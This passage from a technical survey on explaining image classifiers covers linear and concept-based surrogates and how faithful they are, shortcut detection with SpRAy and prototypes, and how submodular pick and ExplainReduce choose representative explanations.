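A surrogate's agreement with the network is different from its accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 images, and a surrogate chooses the same category as the network on 90. The surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if all ten disagreements are on images the network got right, and 100% if they are all on the network's ten mistakes and the surrogate picks the correct category each time. In general, for a network with accuracy A and a surrogate with agreement G, the surrogate's accuracy is at least A + G − 1 and at most 1 − |A − G|.

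*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how closely a linear model can imitate a network that outputs a number instead of a category. Its linearity score, λ, is the R² of the best linear surrogate against the network's outputs across the whole dataset. A score near 1 means that the network behaves almost like a linear model, whatever the true relationship in the data. On an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise, the network predicted the true values well (R² = 0.98), but λ was −0.01 because no straight line resembles the curve.

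The more surprising result came from data on medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate matched the network closely, with λ at 0.92, but its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. If both linear models minimise squared error on the same examples, the difference between them is exactly the linear fit to the network's errors. The surrogate had probably reproduced a systematic error in the network's predictions.

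Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of districts by income. Within that range, λ was about 0.65, and the surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's by 0.199. In the poorest tenth, λ fell to 0.289. In the richest tenth, λ was almost the same as in the middle range, but the surrogate's error was smaller than the network's by 0.086. So a stable fidelity score doesn't mean the network is still reliable on a new kind of input. All of these were regression tasks on tables of numbers, and the study tested no images.

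### Why raw pixels don't work

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. A linear model multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, so brown in the top left corner has the same effect on the "deer" score in every picture. But a deer can stand anywhere in the picture, face either way, and be lighter or darker than the background.

*Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) tested a linear classifier trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The classifier was wrong on 59.7% of test images. It told deer from horses 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On two tasks with pairs of textures, it scored 49.5% and 49.1%, no better than guessing. The paper notes that such a model does not use the fact that its inputs form an image, since shuffling the pixels in the same way in every picture would not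 affect the result.

These figures also suggest a limit on how often a linear surrogate could agree with the network it imitates. The combined network that Urban and colleagues imitated was right on 93.8% of test images. By the formula above, a surrogate that agreed with it on 60% would be right on at least 53.8%, far more than the linear classifier's 40.3%. Agreement much above 46% therefore seems unlikely. The limit may be a little higher, because imitators are sometimes more accurate than the same models trained on labels.

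Making the surrogate more complicated is not enough to make it accurate. Urban and colleagues tried surrogates with up to five nonlinear layers and 31.6 million parameters, but could not get high accuracy without several convolutional layers. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position, so they respond to a pattern wherever it appears. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) had already reported that networks without convolution did poorly on these images at any depth.

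Better inputs make a far greater difference. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), eight kinds of network trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels with all the labels reached between 48.6% and 71.0% accuracy. A model trained on tokens, codes that the large pretrained network DINOv2 assigns to an image, reached 98.0%. Even a plain table matching tokens to categories was right on 96.1% of test images. To make it, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 looked at five example pictures for each token, named the objects in them, and counted which categories went with which token. But DINOv2 was now doing the difficult part of the task, and its workings are no easier to read than the classifier's.

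### Concepts as inputs

Concept-based surrogates replace the pixels with properties that people can name. The simple model might then be

g = 0.05 + 0.60 × snow + 0.20 × pointed ears − 0.10 × collar

where each input is a score for how clearly the picture shows the concept. Something has to compute these scores, and it is usually another neural network.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, built an early surrogate that finds its own concepts. They tested it on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side, each of them a 0, a 1 or a 5. One of their black-box classifiers judged whether the second and third digits were the same. The procedure has five steps:

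1. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns each picture into six numbers.
2. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the six numbers, so they have to account for everything that varies between pictures.
3. A list of ones and zeros selects the numbers that matter for a particular black-box classifier.
4. A small decision tree predicts the classifier's output from the selected numbers. It is a "soft" tree, so each branching point sends a picture partly each way instead of making a sharp choice.
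5. To name a concept, a person changes one of the six numbers, keeps the other five fixed, and sees what changes in the rebuilt picture.

Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise

L = L_I + λ₁ L_F + λ₂ L_E

L_I is large when the decoder rebuilds the pictures badly, and L_F is large when the tree's output differs from the classifier's. L_E penalises concepts that depend on one another, long lists of selected concepts and complicated trees. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these terms, so a developer can trade some fidelity for a simpler tree.

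For the classifier that compared two digits, the surrogate selected two concepts. Varying one changed the second digit, and varying the other changed the third. A tree with eight nodes then agreed with the classifier on 88.2% of pictures. Pan and colleagues used the decoder to make new pictures, choosing values for the two concepts and varying the other four at random. They ran the classifier on these pictures and continued training, which raised agreement to 94.5%. For a classifier that added up all three digits, agreement rose from 51.6% to 73.2%, still lower despite the larger tree of 27 nodes.

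The concepts were easy to recognise because the pictures in this test varied in only a few ways. With ordinary photographs, one of the six numbers could easily mix lighting, pose and background. A person can also read only the tree, not how the extractor produces a concept.

Other methods start with a list of concepts that people have chosen. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) found that imitating the classifier and recognising the concepts can conflict. On records of online purchases, training for both at once gave a fidelity of 97.1% for one neural network. Training the concept model first and then keeping it fixed improved concept recognition slightly but lowered fidelity to 94.7%. In joint training, a concept score can become a less accurate measure of the concept it is named after if that helps the imitation.

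In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to photographs of birds, imitating a network that recognised warblers. They defined fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's scores and the network's. The version with fixed coefficients reached 94.3%, but a surrogate that always answered 0 would reach about 87.4% if the network's average score was close to the share of pictures that showed warblers, about 12.6%.

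A second version scored 98.8%, but it received the network's own score as an extra input, so that result is weak evidence that the concepts explain the network. The concept predictions matched the human labels about 75% of the time in both versions.

### Do the concepts reproduce the output?

Many newer methods look for concepts inside the network, as directions in the long list of activations it computes for each image. These methods need more than black-box access, but they are the most thorough current test of concept-based surrogates. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that earlier evaluations greatly overstated how faithful these methods are.

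Their test, SURF, uses the fact that the last layer of a typical classifier is already linear. Leaving out a constant, the logit for category i is

a_i = α_i × (v_i · h)

Here h is the list of activations entering the last layer, v_i is a direction of length 1, and α_i is a fixed number. The network measures how far the activations point in the direction v_i and multiplies the result by α_i. SURF puts the concepts into the same kind of formula:

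â_i = Σ α_ik × c_ik

The score c_ik measures how strongly the image shows the k-th concept that the method found for category i, and α_ik is the importance the method gave that concept. SURF has no trainable parameters of its own, so it can't compensate for a bad explanation.

Kumar and Ahuja measure two errors. The logit error is the average of |a_i − â_i| over all images and categories. The probability error is half the sum of |p_i − p̂_i| over the categories, averaged over images, where p_i and p̂_i are the probabilities computed from the network's and the surrogate's logits. If the network gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because logits have no common scale across networks and probabilities mostly reflect the top category.

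The researchers checked the test itself by treating the last layer as a perfect explanation and then making parts of it random. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 when the directions were random too. An older test, from ICE, still gave a perfect score with random importances because it doesn't use them. Another, from ConceptSHAP, trains a small network with about a million parameters to connect the concepts to the output. One version of this test matched the classifier's top category on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 97.6% for the completely random one.

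They then compared seven methods on a ResNet-50 that recognised objects in the Caltech-101 dataset, with five concepts per category.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
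| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT had probability errors about as large as the random explanation's. The sparse autoencoder, which learns one shared set of concepts and uses only a few of them for each image, did best, but still misplaced almost a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja attribute part of the problem to methods that look for a category's concepts only in images of that category, since the surrogate must also apply these concepts to all other images. Leftover terms also improve the results of ICE, MCD and HU-MCD, but these terms have no readable meaning and can't appear in an explanation.

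CRAFT's result depends heavily on the measure. It usually picked the right category but had a very large probability error. Its importances come from a sensitivity analysis and were not designed as coefficients in a sum, so the logits were probably far too small, which would spread the probability almost evenly over the categories. Scale can't be the only problem, though, because CRAFT's ranking of all the categories had a correlation of only 0.07 with the network's. Even the sparse autoencoder's ranking reached only 0.37. A user who wants to know why the network preferred "wolf" to "husky" needs a simple model that ranks the categories as the network does.

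More concepts did not reliably help either. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as their number grew, and the gains soon levelled off.

### When the concept labels are wrong

A surrogate can reproduce the network's output and still mislead if its "snow" score doesn't measure snow. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that convert a trained network's activations into concept scores and predict the category from those scores. The paper uses "surrogate" to mean the concept labels, which come from a vision-language model (one trained on both pictures and text) instead of from people.

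Wrong labels do little harm if the mistakes are random. If a quarter of the "snow" labels are flipped at random, pictures with snow carry the label 75% of the time and pictures without snow carry it 25% of the time. A concept model trained on enough of these pictures learns scores near 0.75 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

Systematic mistakes do not cancel in this way. If the labelling model writes "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept model learns to detect water, and more pictures only make it more certain. Schmalwasser and colleagues express the condition as

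E[ (c̃ − c) × h ] = 0

Here c̃ is the supplied label, c is the true one, and h is an activation. If this average is zero for every activation, training on the supplied labels gives the same concept model as training on the true ones. That happens when the labels are right, or when the mistakes are unrelated to anything the network detects. Strictly, random flips move the average away from zero by pulling all scores towards 0.5, but they don't change the order of the scores.

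The researchers tested this on artificial pictures from 36 categories, each showing a single object whose true shape, colour and texture they knew. They measured category accuracy twice, once with a classifier trained on the concept scores and once with the correct rule for turning concepts into categories.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Categories right, trained classifier | Categories right, correct rule |
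|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not be used to detect problems with the concepts. It can learn to use a badly named score as well as a correctly named one. Grounding DINO's 85% is also misleading, because that model rarely detected the concepts in these pictures. Each concept is probably absent from most of them, so "absent" is usually the correct answer.

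On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations, and the final classifier can recover it. For the same reason, a global surrogate with concept inputs may agree closely with the network even if the concept names are wrong.

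Learning the concepts from a different collection of pictures causes similar errors. In the most extreme case, the concept model was right 98% of the time on pictures from the collection it learned from and 77% of the time on the new ones. A developer can estimate this risk without concept labels by training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The easier the collections were to tell apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

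### Shortcuts that affect few images

Average agreement over all images gives little weight to a rare shortcut. Suppose rulers appear in 1% of a set of skin images, and the network classifies nearly every mole beside a ruler as malignant. A surrogate with no concept for rulers might agree with the network on only 20% of the images with rulers but 98% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 98% = 97.2%. Adding a ruler concept that worked perfectly would raise this to only 98.0%, a difference of about eight images in a test set of 1,000.

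R² has the same problem. A concept that appears in a share p of the images and changes the output by b adds a variance of b² × p × (1 − p), provided it is unrelated to the other concepts. For the ruler, with b = 0.8 and p = 0.01, that is about 0.006. If the network's output has a total variance of 0.2, leaving out the ruler lowers R² by only about 0.03. Even if someone had included the ruler, a penalty on the number of concepts could easily remove it.

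Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, found such differences in real data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They compared a surrogate's average fidelity with its fidelity for the worst-served group:

gap = average fidelity − lowest fidelity in any group

Fidelity was up to 21% lower than average for some groups. Giving the groups equal weight in training, or focusing on the group with the worst fit, reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them. The data were tables rather than images, and the groups, such as men and women, were known in advance, whereas someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no list of groups to check.

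The disagreements can help reveal a missing concept. In the skin photograph example, the surrogate without a ruler concept would disagree with the network on 278 of 10,000 photographs, and 80 of those 278 would contain a ruler. Rulers would appear in 29% of the disagreements but only 1% of the whole collection, so a person who looked through a few dozen disagreements would have a good chance of noticing the rulers.

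## Selecting a few explained images to represent the classifier

Someone who runs LIME on a large collection can't read every explanation, so they must choose which ones to examine. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term budget, B, for the number of explanations a person is willing to examine. Their procedure, submodular pick, looks for a small set of at most B explained examples that together show the features the classifier relies on. They worked out the procedure for text but left open a problem that arises when applying it to images.

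### How submodular pick works

1. Run LIME on all n examples and put the absolute values of the coefficients in a matrix W, with one row per example and one column per feature. W_ij is 0 if the explanation of example i leaves out feature j.
2. Give each feature an importance, the square root of its column sum: I_j = √( Σᵢ W_ij ).
3. Define the coverage c(V) of a set of examples V as the total importance of all features that have a non-zero coefficient in at least one example in V.
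4. Start with no examples and keep adding the one that raises coverage the most, until there are B of them.

The square root stops common features from dominating. A feature whose column adds up to 100 times as much as another's counts only ten times as much. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the formula without the square root, so software based on the survey may select different examples.

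Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a feature to be more important if it helps explain many examples. However, a column sum can be the same for many small coefficients as for one large one. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 0.9 in a single image is as important as one with a coefficient of 0.1 in each of nine images.

Coverage also treats every non-zero coefficient alike, so the explanations have to be short, and K-Lasso keeps them short. LIME's default ridge regression gives nearly every region a non-zero coefficient, so a single image would cover everything visible in it, even if most of it barely mattered.

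### An example with four images

Suppose a classifier labels animals as wolves, and someone has already matched the regions of four photographs to four named features. The coefficients in this example are made up.

| Image | Head | Fur | Snow | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Column sum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
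| Importance | 0.894 | 0.707 | 1.265 | 0.548 |

Image C covers the head and the snow, for a coverage of 2.16. This is higher than A (1.60), B (1.26) and D (1.25), so the procedure picks C first. A would then add only the fur, raising coverage by 0.71, and B would add nothing, because C already shows snow. D would add the fur and the collar, raising coverage by 1.25, so the procedure picks D second, and coverage reaches its maximum of 3.41.

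Nothing in the procedure favors image B, whose classification depends on the snow more than any other image's. The person sees snow in C, but next to a head that also counts, so they can't tell that snow alone is sometimes enough. They also miss A, the only photograph where the head matters a great deal, and instead see D, which has the weakest coefficients. With a budget of three, A and B would tie for the last place, each with a gain of zero.

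Coverage counts which features appear, regardless of how strongly the classifier relies on them. It also doesn't account for mistakes, because the matrix does not record whether the classifier was right. For example, B might be a husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf. A hundred more huskies like it would make snow more important, but none of them would add coverage once C was selected.

The procedure could multiply each feature's importance by its largest coefficient among the selected images, instead of by 1. The four images would then score 0.82, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.24, and the procedure would select B first and A second. The collar would be covered only if a third image were selected. This version prioritizes features the classifier relies on strongly over weak or unusual ones, which may not suit someone who mainly wants to see variety.

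### Why greedy selection comes close to the best

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 images from 1,000, too many to try them all. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Greedy selection is a shortcut that can miss the best set. Suppose six features are equally important. One image covers features 1, 2, 4 and 5, another covers 1, 2 and 3, and another covers 4, 5 and 6. If only two images can be chosen, greedy selection starts with the image that covers four features and ends up covering five, although the other two images together cover all six.

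It can't do much worse than this, because coverage is submodular: adding an image to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. As *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) puts it, submodularity describes diminishing returns. In symbols, if the set S is contained in T and image a is in neither, then

c(S ∪ {a}) − c(S) ≥ c(T ∪ {a}) − c(T)

Coverage has this property because an image increases coverage only through features missing from the set, and a larger set is missing fewer features. Coverage also starts at zero and never falls when an image is added. These facts are enough to prove a guarantee.

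Let M be the coverage of the best possible set of B images, and let c be the coverage greedy selection has reached so far. Adding all B images from the best set would bring coverage to at least M, so together they would add at least M − c. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that much too. At least one of them must therefore add (M − c)/B or more by itself, and the greedy step takes an image that is at least as good. Each step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap, so after B steps

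c ≥ [ 1 − (1 − 1/B)^B ] × M

This guarantees 75% of the best coverage for a budget of two, 67% for five and 65% for ten. However large the budget, the guarantee never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* uses a similar greedy search to rank the regions within one image, and acknowledges that interactions inside a network can break submodularity in that setting. Submodular pick avoids this problem because its coverage depends only on a finished table of coefficients. For the same reason, its guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of those coefficients.

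The table can take a long time to compute. Madsen and colleagues call this a major challenge, because LIME has to explain every example before selection can begin. At the 4.4 seconds per image measured in *Inpainting Insights*, 10,000 images would take about 12 hours. Their survey mentions a proposal by Sangroya and colleagues to choose in advance which examples to explain.

### Regions of different images have no common meaning

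In text, each column of the matrix stands for a word, and "Posting" is the same word in every newsgroup post. Regions with the same number in different images have no shared meaning, so their column sums are meaningless, as are the importance and coverage computed from them. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that images would need a measure that is comparable across regions, such as colour histograms, and left this for future work.

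Matching regions across images by number would, at best, select images that cover different positions in the picture rather than different things. SLIC starts from evenly spaced centres, so region 7 might lie in roughly the same part of most pictures. Quickshift's numbering doesn't provide even this rough match in position.

Giving every region of every image its own column does not help either, because no two images would then share a feature and the procedure could not detect repetition. Each image's coverage would be the sum of the square roots of its coefficients. Ten regions with coefficients of 0.09 would score 10 × √0.09 = 3, while a single region with 0.9 would score √0.9 ≈ 0.95. An image whose classification depends entirely on one small shortcut would therefore rank below an image whose evidence is spread out.

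Madsen and colleagues think this difficulty explains why so little work of this kind exists. They found very few methods that combine local explanations into a view of the whole model, and most of those work only on tabular data.

### A sonar study that used the name

One paper, *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024), appears to have applied the method to images. Natarajan and Nambiar collected 2,989 sonar pictures of fish, people, mines, planes, ships and the sea floor. They trained networks to tell these apart and explained the best network with what they call SP-LIME, the usual short name for LIME with submodular pick.

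They use the name SP-LIME for a different method, a version of LIME that hides superpixels instead of single pixels, and they call Quickshift and SLIC submodular optimisation algorithms. In one case they divided a picture of a plane into 186 superpixels, used 300 perturbed samples, and highlighted the parts that supported the label. They explained one picture at a time, without a matrix covering several images, a budget, or selection by coverage.

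LIME works on images by hiding superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui explain that it makes them with Quickshift by default. The sonar study reports that its SP-LIME took 52.7 seconds for 1,000 samples, while LIME took 66.8. This compares two ways of perturbing an image, so it is not evidence of how well submodular pick chooses images.

### Giving regions shared names

The simplest repair, which follows Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion, is to describe every region of every image by its colours, group regions with similar colours, and use one column for each group. Snow, clouds and white fur would then probably share a column, so a person who saw one of them would appear to have seen them all.

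*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) names the regions instead. For collections of birds and cars, people label the parts in 15% of the images in each category. A bird's parts are its head, beak, eye, chest, wings, tail and foot, and the rest is background. For each new image, the software finds a similar-looking labelled image with the animal facing the same way. It then matches each SLIC superpixel in the new image to a point in the labelled one, using the features a network computes at both places, and copies that point's label. In a test on 158 ImageNet categories, it labelled 84% of superpixels correctly on average.

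The method explains each photograph with minimal sufficient sets of superpixels rather than with LIME. A set is sufficient if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original score when everything outside the set is blurred, and minimal if no smaller part of it achieves this. One photograph can have several such sets. Naming the parts in a set turns it into a rule such as "head, wing and beak", which can apply to many photographs. A greedy procedure then picks the rule that explains the most images, removes those images, and repeats. Coverage here means the share of images that the chosen rules explain, whereas in submodular pick it means the total importance of the features shown.

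This gives the columns meaning, but the labels are sometimes wrong. If the errors were independent, a rule with three parts would have all three right only about 60% of the time. The single label "background" also puts snow, grass and water in one column. Rathore and Tadepalli removed the background altogether for rules about how parts are arranged, such as a head above a body, because they did not find it informative, but someone looking for shortcuts would want to keep it. Rathore and Tadepalli also point out that their rules are not surrogates, because the same rule may hold for several categories.

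Named concepts could serve as columns too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides concepts rather than regions in an image and measures how a black-box model responds. The sizes of those responses could fill the matrix directly, with one column for snow and one for fur. The paper also tests whether the average size of such scores reflects how much a classifier uses the concepts. The researchers trained classifiers with an artificial shortcut, at rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose, the classifiers could rely more on the shortcut and less on the real content of the images, so the scores for real concepts should have shrunk.

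The scores from *Hide and Seek* followed this pattern on both datasets. None of three versions of a rival method, which computes concept scores from the network's activations, did so reliably. This matters for submodular pick because a feature's importance is the square root of its column sum, and a column sum is the average score multiplied by the number of images. If the averages don't follow what the classifier uses, the selection will cover the wrong concepts. If a shortcut isn't on the list of concepts, no column can represent it, and at best the scores for the listed concepts will look suspiciously small.

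### Grouping whole heatmaps

Images can also be compared by treating their heatmaps as pictures, without using regions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is similar to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

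SpRAy first makes a heatmap for each image of a category, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs access to the network's internals. LRP divides the output among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.4 and 0.2. Coloring each region of an image by its LIME coefficient would also give a heatmap, so a black-box version of SpRAy seems possible.

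SpRAy then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size, links each one to those most like it, and uses spectral clustering to sort the resulting network into groups. Spectral clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbouring ones suggests that the heatmaps form clearly separate groups. A person then looks at the few groups instead of every image.

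Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses very well, and SpRAy found four groups of horse images. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider in one group, hurdles and other equestrian surroundings in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from, was present in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

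SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. A deep network trained on the same kind of pictures needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes.

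Both of these shortcuts stay in a predictable place, which suits the method because the software compares small heatmaps point by point, in effect treating each position as a column of data. Photographs with the tag formed two groups, one upright and one wide, probably because resizing put the tag in different places. Snow can lie anywhere around a wolf, so wolves that a network recognises by snow may not end up in one group.

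*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by scoring how cleanly the groups in each category separate, so that a person can begin with the most suspicious categories. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises SpRAy because clustering offers no statistical test for the dataset as a whole. Its method divides every image into the same fixed blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between models. Its columns are explicitly image positions, so it presumably has the same trouble with shortcuts whose position varies between images.

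Delzer and Bender (2026) provide the most direct recent test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used SpRAy instead of human labels to divide images into groups with and without a shortcut. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small, but they know of no other broadly suitable tool apart from labelling by hand.

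### Prototypes of how a network uses concepts

When a shortcut appears in different places in different images, clustering works better if each column stands for a pattern rather than a position. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) use one column for each neuron in a given layer. Each neuron responds to some pattern, such as feathers or red colour. For each image, they use LRP to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and put the results in a list, ν. Two images with flamingos in different corners can then have very similar lists.

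For each category, their method, PCX, fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists from the training images:

p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each term N describes a cloud of similar predictions with centre μ and spread Σ, and the weights λ add up to 1. Flamingos standing in water might form one cloud and close-up views another. The centre of each cloud is a prototype. No real image lies exactly there, so PCX shows the closest one. The difference ν − μ shows how a new prediction departs from its prototype, for example by relying more on water and less on red.

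This revealed several problems in ImageNet. For the "carton" category, the most characteristic concept was a faint grey watermark with Chinese characters across the whole picture. Other prototypes contained dogs with tennis balls or white wolves behind fences, and one for "tiger cat" consisted of tigers. Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of cats sitting in cartons among the images that fitted the carton prototype badly. This cluster got its own prototype only when they allowed more prototypes.

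Their measure of coverage differs from both of those above. They took eight related categories, such as kinds of cat, made one prototype for each, and counted how often a new image's prediction was closest to the right prototype. Guessing would give 12.5%. With relevance, the scores for three networks were 56%, 67% and 71%, compared with 28%, 40% and 36% with the neurons' peak activations. So a neuron's contribution to the answer describes a prediction better than how strongly the neuron fired. The test is less informative about shortcuts, because it checks whether prototypes tell categories apart, not whether they separate two reasons for the same answer.

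More prototypes gave better coverage but were less stable when the training images changed. Estimates of spread also become unreliable when there are few images, which is again a problem for rare shortcuts. Each neuron's column has a constant meaning but no name, so a person has to work out what the neuron responds to from example pictures. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the approach to networks that outline or locate objects, and labels each new prediction as ordinary or as an outlier.

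### Selecting surrogates by what they can predict

All the methods so far evaluate a selection by which features or patterns it shows. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) instead measure how many of the classifier's predictions a selection can reproduce. They had noticed that the local surrogate for one item often works nearly as well for many others, so most of a large collection of surrogates may be redundant.

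ExplainReduce takes m local surrogates and n items and tries every surrogate on every item. The results go into a loss matrix:

L_ij = ℓ( g_i(x_j), f(x_j) )

Here g_i is the i-th surrogate, f is the black-box model, and ℓ measures how far apart their outputs are. For numerical outputs, ℓ is the squared difference. Coverage is the share of items for which at least one selected surrogate has a loss of at most ε, a chosen tolerance. An invented example with ε = 0.10 illustrates this.

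| Surrogate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Greedy selection picks R first because it covers three items. Adding P covers item 3 and brings coverage to 100%. If each item uses whichever of the two fits it better, the average loss is 0.0625. P and Q would also have covered every item, with an average loss of only 0.045. Both pairs have the same coverage because coverage depends only on whether each item's loss is below the tolerance.

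Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore offer two alternatives. One minimises the average loss directly. The other maximises a mixture of coverage and the reduction in loss, weighted equally by default, and they found that it gave the best balance. Greedy selection still isn't perfect. In the table above, minimising the loss step by step also begins with R and ends with R and P. But all three versions have the same kind of guarantee as submodular pick, though in the version that minimises loss, the guarantee applies to the reduction in loss instead of coverage.

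They tested the procedure on twelve datasets, using surrogates from LIME and several other methods. About five surrogates often matched the full set of 500 on items outside the training data, and sometimes did slightly better. Adding more brought little improvement. Explaining every item first was also unnecessary, since a random sample of a few hundred usually contained five good surrogates. This would save much of the computation that Madsen and colleagues complain about.

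On a synthetic dataset made from four linear rules, the selected surrogates closely matched the true rules. On simulated particle collisions, four surrogates were consistent with what physicists know about telling quarks from gluons.

The paper compares ExplainReduce with submodular pick and two other ways of combining local explanations. One, GLocalX, merges simple if-then rules into a smaller set. The other, by Li and colleagues, uses integer programming, an exact but slow kind of optimisation, and counts an item as covered if it lies within a fixed distance of a selected explanation. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict people's incomes from census records, ExplainReduce matched or beat all three on loss and coverage. ExplainReduce and submodular pick finished in seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds. Results on the other datasets were similar, except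 that GLocalX had a slight advantage on one.

ExplainReduce outperformed submodular pick on loss and coverage, but these are the measures it is designed to optimise, and the comparison used its own definitions of them. Submodular pick is meant to show a person a variety of features, so it does not account for whether a surrogate predicts anything beyond its own example. The comparison shows that submodular pick is a poor way to build a replacement for the model, but tests with people are needed to determine whether it is also a poor way to choose examples for inspection.

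For some datasets, including Adult, a single linear model fitted to all the data had a lower loss on new items than the full set of local surrogates, but it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of items.

### What images would require

All twelve datasets were tables and contained no images. They covered subjects such as air quality, used cars, gas turbines, spam and molecules. The telescope data, for instance, had ten numbers for each event instead of a picture.

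ExplainReduce couldn't fill in its loss matrix if it used ordinary LIME surrogates for images. The surrogate for the guitar photograph accepts only masks of that photograph, so it can't make a prediction for a photograph of bread. ExplainReduce could compute only the entries that pair each surrogate with its own image. Each surrogate would cover at most one image, so five surrogates would cover at most 1% of a collection of 500.

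The surrogates would need inputs that exist for every image, such as scores for snow, fur and collars. They would then have all the problems of concept scores, including wrong labels and missing concepts. Each surrogate would also have to describe how the classifier responds to changes in these scores near one image, so someone would have to alter the concepts in the picture, as *Hide and Seek* does by hiding them.

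To choose which of the five surrogates applies to a new image, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one that belongs to the most similar training item. They measure similarity by straight-line distance between the items' features, but recommend choosing whatever distance suits the data. For photographs, that would probably mean comparing the activations of a trained network, because straight-line distance between raw pixels mostly reflects brightness and position.

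Five might also not be enough. The finding relies on the classifier behaving similarly for many items, and a network with 1,000 categories may need a separate set of surrogates for each category.

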